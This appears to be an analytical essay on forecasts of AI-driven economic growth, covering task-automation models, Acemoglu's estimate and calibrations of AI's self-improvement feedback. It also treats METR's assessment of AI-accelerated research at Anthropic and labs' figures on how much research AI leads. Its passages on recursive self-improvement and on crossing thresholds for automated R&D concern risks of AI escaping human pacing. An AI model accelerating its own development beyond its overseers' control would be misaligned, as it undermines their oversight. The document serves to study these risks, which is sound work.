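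If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This second scenario starts at 4.2 percent growth, well above the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if its assumption about machines is right.

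Growth is slow because better machines help only with tasks machines can do, and the tasks left to people hold back the rest. The cause isn't pessimism about research. In the private business version, 1 percent more research spending eventually makes machines about 1.4 percent better. That ratio corresponds to r in the research equation and is almost the same as the value Chan and colleagues use for AI software.

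As in the network model of Davidson and colleagues, growth eventually explodes if the strength of the feedback is above 1. Jones and Tonetti derive an approximate formula for it, with all rates in percent a year:

feedback strength = [0.5 + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / 3

Here 0.5 is the assumed rate at which people improve at a given task, and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output. At the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent, the strength is almost exactly 1 with an elasticity of 0.3, about 0.9 with an elasticity of 0.2, and about 1.3 with an elasticity of 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.3, raising the automation rate to 4 percent, as in the computer industry, doubles the strength to about 2.

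The model that supports slow growth is very close to the threshold for explosive growth. In the full private business version, the strength is 0.95, and growth rises towards 19 percent a year in the very long run. With a strength of 0.90, it would rise to only 9 percent. Jones's own view is that growth could explode, but slowly.

Long-run growth also depends on whether any essential tasks always need people. Growth explodes if machines can do every task, but if 3 percent of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the private business version, however, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years.

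The projections are still changing between drafts, though their general shape has changed less than the numbers. The January draft put the gain by 2060 at 19 percent instead of 13. In newer simulations that Jones showed in May, growth in the fast version reaches 13 percent in 2040, up from nearly 10 percent in the earlier simulations.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast doesn't need a model of research at all. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimates that AI will raise US productivity by about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. His estimate multiplies four numbers:

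19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% = 0.7%

The first three are the exposure, adoption and labour-cost figures that the IMF team also uses, and the first two together mean that AI affects about 4.6 percent of the economy. The last is labour's share of total costs. This is a standard way to add up cost savings when changes are small. Few economists object to the method, but they disagree about the inputs.

Two of these estimates are out of date because AI has improved. The 19.9 percent comes from 2023 ratings of which tasks language models could speed up, made before AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves. The 27 percent is the average saving in early experiments where people wrote documents or answered customers with help from an AI assistant. In 2026, Jones reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had outperformed every human on the company's two-hour coding exam. When AI does a whole task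 alone, the firm saves nearly all the labour cost, less the price of computing.

The adoption figure has held up better, although it comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. Shenk reported in May 2026 that fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors had adopted AI, according to US Census data. Labour's share of costs has changed little.

Replacing the outdated numbers raises the estimate but leaves it far below 30 percent growth. Doubling exposure, adoption and savings together multiplies it by eight, to 5.6 percent over ten years, or a little over half a percentage point a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached about 0.7 points a year after questioning some of Acemoglu's inputs, according to Jones and Tonetti. This method gives a much higher estimate only if AI keeps spreading to new tasks throughout the decade or speeds up research.

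Acemoglu doubts that AI will spread that far. He divides work into easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks, like transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, like treating a persistent cough or teaching teenagers, depend on circumstances, and it may take years to find out whether someone did them well. He argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate what an average person does. Much of health care, which is about 18 percent of US output, consists of hard tasks.

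Anton Korinek replies that difficulty is a continuum, and that AI has steadily become able to do harder tasks. AI systems now pass medical licensing and bar exams, but these exams have answer keys, so by Acemoglu's definition of hard tasks they are closer to transcription than to treating patients. Shenk adds that robots still struggle to fold laundry. The evidence so far favours Korinek on cognitive work that someone can check, but it doesn't settle much about other work.

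### How fast AI would have to take over tasks

Epoch AI argues that economists overrate weak links. Its model, GATE, includes them, with a default elasticity of about 0.61, and still produces growth above 30 percent once AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI then turned on the optional settings for weaker research incentives and uncertain investors, and also assumed that displaced workers can't change tasks. With all three changes, growth was 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

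These results are consistent with the finite gains calculated above, because a limited total gain can still arrive quickly. GATE's 50 percent gain from unlimited AI labour on a third of tasks, with displaced workers idle, amounts to 2 percent a year if it takes 20 years and 22 percent a year if it takes two. Epoch AI's simulations automate tasks very fast, so the gains arrive within a few years. With an elasticity of 0.3, the total gain would be about 12 percent instead of 50, or 6 percent a year over two years. Epoch AI's rebuttal therefore relies on both a higher elasticity and much faster automation than Jones and Tonetti assume.

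Epoch AI considers the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI also counts a task as automated once AI can do it, which may be years before most firms let it. Despite its criticism of economists, it concludes only that nobody should be nearly certain that explosive growth will happen, or that it won't.

Davidson and colleagues reply that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's equations can be used to estimate how fast that is. As long as machines stay plentiful enough to keep capital's share of income steady, output per person grows at the rate people improve, plus the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For 30 percent growth, AI would have to take over about 16 percent of the remaining human tasks every year (half of them every four years) if the elasticity is 0.3,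 or about 10 percent a year if it is 0.61. The historical automation rate is 1.7 percent a year in private business and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. Even the computer industry's rate would produce growth of only about 6.5 percent at the lower elasticity.

Someone who expects explosive growth soon must therefore believe that automation will run six to ten times as fast as it has since 1950, and sustain that pace in nursing, construction and teaching as well as in offices. Expecting growth to stay near 2 or 3 percent means assuming that automation won't double its pace, even though AI can already do a good deal of work that earlier machines couldn't. The second assumption looks harder to defend for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. Jones's examples of work likely to need people for decades are mostly physical or personal, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient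 with dementia at night.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes those examples. It predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of them the economy needs for growth, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The prediction depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade. The main evidence that they will is that the length of the tasks AI can complete on computers is increasing rapidly, along with some early demonstrations of robot dexterity. Self-driving cars are a discouraging comparison, since, as Jones points out, they completed a desert race organised by the US military more than 20 years ago, in 2005.

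Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. A shortage of workers can't hold back an economy that doesn't need them, but such an economy can still have other weak links, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one. If every robot and data centre needs electricity, nothing can replace it, and its supply grows by 10 percent a year, output can't keep growing by 30 percent a year unless machines also use electricity about 18 percent more efficiently each year.

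## How strong self-improvement is now

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, which makes it easier to believe that automation could proceed six to ten times as fast as in the past. It is harder to tell whether each improvement leads to another at least as large, which would keep progress accelerating without extra people or chips. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this feedback has a little over half the strength needed for that, but seems to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough and say they have almost no evidence for one of its three inputs.

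### A condition with three factors

Suppose a lab permanently raises its research effort by 1 percent. Effort here means everything that goes into improving algorithms, including the researchers, the AI agents that help them and the chips that run experiments. The extra effort produces better algorithms, which make the lab's AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if this adds more than 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as:

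return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The *return to research*, the ratio r in the research equation, is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort is 1 percent higher. The *response of effort to capability* is the extra research effort a lab gets from one more point of AI capability. The *response of capability to algorithms* is the number of capability points AI gains from more efficient algorithms.

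All three factors matter while people still do much of the work. In the fully automated case described earlier, the second and third multiply to 1, so only r matters.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Staff at leading labs has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort also tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. This method is accurate only while algorithms improve at a steady pace.

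They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains its method, which combines many benchmarks into one scale because most become too easy within a few years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Comparing models' scores with their training computation gives a response of about 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points and tripling efficiency adds about 7. The figure assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as much as the equivalent amount of extra computation.

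For acceleration to sustain itself, the remaining factor then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether this condition is met by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers little help when Sonnet was released. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point ((ln 4)/16 = 0.087). To meet the condition, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold.

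The three factors multiply to 0.56, which is still a lot of feedback. A 1 percent rise in effort leads to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.3 percent. Growth in staff and chips therefore has more than twice the effect it would have without feedback, but progress would still slow if that growth stopped.

### How sensitive the answer is

The next table shows results for different yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency and different productivity gains over the 16 points. Research effort still triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues published only the result for a threefold efficiency gain and a fourfold productivity gain; the others are new calculations with their formula. The last three columns show the product of the three factors, which has to be above 1.

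| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point | Product if uplift is 4 times | If 2 times | If 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 6 times | 1.63 | 9.4% | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7.3% | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Cunningham and colleagues attribute the 2.5-fold rate to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which extrapolates from experiments on small models to much larger training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a gain of about sixfold. The tenfold rate comes from a 2026 estimate by Ho that includes training after the initial, text-predicting stage. At that rate, a fourfold uplift meets the condition.

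The lower uplifts come from a METR survey of technical workers, who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These uplifts work out to 2 to 4 percent per point, which is too little to meet the condition even with the tenfold rate.

The threshold depends as much on the growth of research effort as on algorithmic progress. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, the threshold falls to 9.7 percent, and if effort quadruples, it rises to 19 percent. A high estimate of recent algorithmic progress is therefore of little use without an estimate of how much effort grew in the same years. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may recently have grown much more than threefold.

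### Algorithms that need larger training runs

The threefold rate may overstate what better algorithms could do on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removed innovations one at a time, and measured how much more computation the models needed to predict text equally well. Most innovations made training less than twice as efficient. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in today's language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

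Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the missing gain depends on scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage, but that is a long extrapolation, since none of their own models had more than 29 million parameters. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data multiplies the gain by 3.7. With smaller innovations included, the total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. That rate is below the 2.5-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and would put the threshold in the calibration at 23 percent.

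If gains come only with larger training runs, an AI improving itself on a fixed set of chips can't achieve them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training computation, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect.

Scale also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which older design is used for comparison. *Mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if labs kept training larger and larger models of this kind without inventing anything new, efficiency would rise by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but wouldn't rise at all relative to ordinary transformers.

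Cunningham and colleagues suggest, in reply to this objection, that researchers found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected such runs, and that they would look for other kinds if the supply of chips were fixed. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the bias is small if a lab compares its algorithms every few months, because training runs don't grow much in between. In his hypothetical example, a lab measures a yearly gain of about 3.3-fold, which would have been 2.5-fold without the growth in computation.

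Davidson considers such a correction minor, but it would lower the return to research by about a quarter and raise the threshold from 15 to 20 percent. His reply also applies better to a lab's internal figures than to the threefold estimate in the calibration, which comes from a period when training computation grew by about seven orders of magnitude.

More recent evidence, though, suggests that algorithms contributed more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates have usually been too high. If training runs grew less than people thought, something else must explain more of the improvement.

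Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency accounts for about 7 of those points, so the calibration in effect attributes half of recent progress to algorithms. If algorithms account for all 14 points, and research effort tripled, the threshold falls to 7.8 percent and the fourfold uplift is enough. Kaplan's word "dominated" implies that the share due to algorithms is between half and all, at least for Anthropic.

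Kaplan still describes computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This can be true even if training runs are modest, because labs use most of their research computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

"Algorithmic progress" also includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. In small training runs, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The feedback loop can capture such gains only if AI gets good at producing and selecting data as well as at writing code. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering text gives a one-time boost, but that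 AI could help build the exercises that later models practise on.

Much higher estimates of algorithmic progress usually measure catch-up rather than how fast the leading lab is improving. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computation newer models need to match older ones fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Such estimates are higher when the older model used computation wastefully. They are useful for predicting how soon a smaller lab can catch up.

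### From faster engineers to faster research

The fourfold uplift comes from a survey in which staff estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think they very likely overestimated it. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so its result isn't quite comparable with the 16-point gap between the other two models. An earlier METR trial, published in 2025, found that AI made experienced software developers slower. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

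A larger problem is that engineers are only one input to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. Quadrupling labour without adding computation therefore makes progress only 2.1 times as fast. This lowers the 9 percent per point to 4.8 percent, and the product of the three factors from 0.56 to 0.31. *My picture of the present in AI* reduces the effect further, estimating that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up overall AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold, because engineering is only part of research labour and algorithms are only one source of AI progress.

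Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the response of effort without surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training and running AI implies that one more point on the index is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running them gives the increase in total effort. If that share were 10 percent, each point would add 1.5 to 3 percent. To reach the 15 percent threshold, labs would have to spend at least half their research budgets on running AI, and at the lower estimate even the whole budget would fall just short. No lab publishes the share, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests it has been rising quickly.

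All these calculations use the average gain per point of capability, but the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If productivity rose only 1.2-fold over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent gain would be 15 percent a point, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response of productivity to capability has been increasing. This makes intuitive sense, because early language models could barely write a working program, so a slightly better one saved researchers almost no time.

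### Whether experiments hold research back

If AI labour becomes plentiful, its value will depend on how well it can make up for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, high enough for researchers to make up for limited computation by choosing and designing experiments better.

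But labs may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones. The cost of an experiment that size has risen faster than wages because the best models have grown so much. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computation, the elasticity was about zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help either, because they make each experiment cheaper but also raise the standard a model must meet to count as near the frontier.

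The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every lab always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The near-zero estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time, though a wrong but constant ratio would affect it little. The estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing for experiments shows how uncertain the ratio is.

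The choice of elasticity matters a great deal for fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Tadepalli's formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, and progress then accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which is more than the 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use. If the elasticity is below 1, AI labour eventually stops helping. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, and in that case human researchers would already be enough to make it accelerate.

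### What METR found at Anthropic

For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by the outside evaluator METR, a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks and method, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

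If AI was responsible for 80 percent of a doubling in the pace of progress, it made that pace about 1.8 times as fast. Over the same 16 points, that is roughly 4 percent a point, close to the survey's 4.8 percent after adjusting for computation. The two figures aren't fully independent, since both concern Anthropic, but they rely on different kinds of evidence. Tadepalli thinks AI's contribution is smaller. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computation, and counting that computation separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

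Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reported seeing no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A doubled pace of progress isn't proof of self-sustaining acceleration. Burtsev points out that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A lab can speed up by adding chips and people while its self-improvement feedback remains weak. Progress at a lab that has just passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration may at first look like the result of an unusually productive year.

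The evidence supports Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion for the period since early 2025 as a whole. Rejecting it requires accepting both a high estimate of algorithmic progress and the fourfold uplift without correction, and the known problems with the uplift figure mostly make it too high. The conclusion is much less certain for the most recent models. If their contribution to research is rising steeply and algorithms improve much faster than threefold a year, the feedback could already be close to the threshold. The calibration also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and so adds feedback from outside the lab.

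### Faster AI research without faster economic growth

Even if the feedback passes the threshold, economic growth may not accelerate, because AI only has to get better at improving algorithms to keep the loop going. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *narrow* capability, in contrast to the *broad* capabilities that businesses would pay for. AI might become excellent at making training runs cheaper while remaining mediocre at running a warehouse or dealing with an angry customer.

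Broad capabilities accelerate only if algorithmic gains keep carrying over to them. Suppose each 1 percent improvement in algorithms speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.2 percent but reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. Once algorithms are 100 times as efficient, they improve 2.5 times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities improve only 0.63 times as fast as they did at the start. The effect on broad capabilities could shrink like this if practical work requires data that better algorithms can't supply.

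Much of the evidence for acceleration is narrow in this sense. METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures from OpenAI on how well its models predict text before any further training. A measure of their prediction error has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But the test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which is the kind of material AI research depends on.

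Businesses report much smaller effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Slow adoption could explain part of this gap, so the gap doesn't show that the models lack broad capabilities.

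AI research could also accelerate only briefly if AI speeds up only some parts of it. Suppose that training a model has two steps that each account for half the computation. If AI eliminates almost all the computation in one step, training becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on that step adds almost nothing. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, software that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double that use. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations *growth spurts*.

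A METR experiment in July 2026 had a similar result on a small scale. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of computing. The published curve comes from a single run, and newer agents may keep making progress for longer.

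A narrow acceleration in AI progress could still turn into a broad one quite suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while trying to score better on benchmarks, discovers how to learn a new job from very few examples. Models that could do this would be useful to nearly every employer.

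## When AI begins to drive growth

In the two-part model, AI output starts to outgrow the rest of the economy on a single day, called the activation time. In practice, the change will be more gradual. AI already writes code and runs experiments for the labs that build it, and it has taken on more of this work month by month. Forecasters still have to choose an event to mark the start, and the events they choose can be more than ten years apart.

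### What counts as the start

The loosest definition comes from *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held in July 2025. It counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation of that research. By this definition, automation began years ago, because programmers have long used language models to complete lines of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is much stricter and reserves the term *recursive self-improvement* for AI that develops its own successors without human help, which hasn't happened yet.

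Growth need not accelerate from either date. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research *automatable* once AI can match human researchers' improvements at the same cost. Labs might keep employing people after that because of regulation or slow adoption. Progress could slow even at a lab that had replaced all its researchers, if the difficulty of finding ideas rose fast enough. The mathematician I. J. Good left out this possibility in 1965 when he wrote that, once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

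A large speed-up could also come before full automation. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument because it left out this possibility.

Models of the whole economy define the start of AI-driven growth either by what AI can do or by how much work it actually does. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses capability. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their share of output in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. The model's median estimate for the length of takeoff is 3.6 years.

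Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, counts from the first year of a wave of automation that takes 15 years to run through the leading economies. Growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year as machines take over tasks along an S-shaped curve. His equations give these dates:

| Share of today's human tasks that machines have taken over | Years since the wave began | Growth at that date |
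|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.0% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 3.9% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 7.7% |
| 90% | 12.1 | 15.4% |
| 100% | 15 | 18.0% |

Going from 20 to 100 percent takes about ten and a half years in Latham-Proença's model and 3.6 in Davidson's. These figures are compatible because Davidson's measures how much cognitive work AI could do, while Latham-Proença's measures how much of all work machines actually do. But two people who agree on everything in this table could still put the activation time seven years apart, if one means when the first tasks are automated and the other means when machines do half the work.

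### A gradual start has an equivalent date

For long-range forecasts, it's possible to avoid much of this argument. Suppose the growth advantage of AI output doesn't jump to its full value, D, but rises to it in a straight line over B years. Its average during the build-up is D/2, so by the end the logarithm of the ratio of AI output to other output has risen by D × B/2. A sudden start at full strength, halfway through the build-up, would have produced exactly the same rise. From then on the two paths are identical:

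ln X = ln X₀ + D × (t − B/2)

Once a five-year build-up is complete, its effect is therefore the same as that of a sudden start two and a half years into it. With the base-case advantage of 0.23, the two paths differ most at that point, when the AI share is 3.3 percent with the build-up and 2.9 percent with the sudden start. On both paths, the share is 5.1 percent after five years and 14.4 percent after ten.

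The halfway rule applies only when the build-up is symmetrical. If most of the gain comes late, the equivalent sudden start comes later than halfway. For example, an advantage that grows with the square of time is equivalent to a sudden start after 3.3 of the five years.

The rule also works only if the advantage levels off. If the advantage kept rising by 0.046 a year, a forecaster who fitted a constant advantage of 0.23 would estimate the start as year 2.5 using data from year 5, year 0 using data from year 10, and year −20 using data from year 20. An estimated start date that keeps moving earlier as data come in would suggest that growth is faster than exponential.

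### What the labs count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most direct published measure of the share of AI research that AI does. In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The paper also reports how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing.

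The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method behind that figure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of it.

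If the AI-led share followed a logistic curve through the February and August figures, it would have passed half in October 2026 and would reach 90 percent in February 2027. But two points are far too few to establish a curve, and people probably still lead the hardest parts of the work, such as deciding what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

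The index also counts who leads the work, not how fast the work goes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous nineteen months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So the measured acceleration began at least four months before Claude led even 1 percent of the research. AI may have sped up the work by assisting people long before it led any of it. But METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, although it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. If other factors caused the initial acceleration, its start date is a poor guide to the activation time.

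Even people with full access to a lab's data struggle to say when it crossed a threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

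Google DeepMind's statements on self-improvement seem to conflict. In October 2026, the lab found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

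Both statements could be true, because the October figures describe the pace of progress and Kavukcuoglu was describing its causes. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need a growing contribution from AI just to keep its pace steady. He also used the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps to build its successors, which wouldn't meet Anthropic's definition.

The labs' automation figures aren't comparable either, because they cover different units of work. DeepMind counted code changes, which can be one-line fixes, and reported that about 88 percent still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic rated whole kinds of research task and found none that was fully autonomous. The other 12 percent of DeepMind's code changes therefore doesn't show that DeepMind has automated more than Anthropic.

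Together, the reports support a gradual start that was under way at Anthropic by early 2026, but they give much weaker evidence of one at DeepMind. If the build-up began in October 2025 and takes five years, it is equivalent to a sudden start in the spring of 2028. Nobody knows how long the build-up will take, and each extra year makes that equivalent date six months later.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

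In 2023, Davidson's model gave a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive work, across many runs with different inputs. Subtracting the median length of takeoff puts its start, when AI could do 20 percent of that work, around 2041. This date is approximate because the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median difference.

No one has measured what Davidson's threshold requires, but a related figure suggests that 2041 was much too late. In the data that Korinek and colleagues use, tasks with significant use of Claude make up about 22 percent of task time in cognitive occupations, even when use that only assists a person is counted at half. People may use AI on a task that it couldn't take over, but AI would have to be very bad at that 22 percent for 2041 to look right. Simply moving the start of the model's 3.6-year takeoff to 2026 would be a mistake, because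 if the start date was so far off, the length could easily be wrong too.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

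Revenue forecasts were closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion in July, so the forecast was off by roughly half a year. This record covers little of the economy, since $100 billion is equivalent to about 0.3 percent of US GDP. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities and its makers' revenue would grow. We can't yet test whether they are also underestimating GDP growth, because AI hasn't affected GDP enough to score their forecasts.

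The errors justify some scepticism about late dates for AI-led research. According to Latham-Proença, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Latham-Proença treats this as an informed personal forecast and doesn't build it into his model. Todd's record suggests moving a company leader's date slightly later and a superforecaster's date earlier by a larger amount. But the record covers only 18 months, and one run of fast progress decided most of the forecasts in it, so their results were not independent.

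### Three scenarios that look alike until 2028

Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, model the effects of AI after it is deployed. They define each scenario mainly by how four things change over time: how many tasks AI can affect, how much of that work firms do with AI, how much more productive AI makes it, and how often AI works without a person. They also choose how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers change occupation. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of US workers. The model stops in 2030 because it has no robots.

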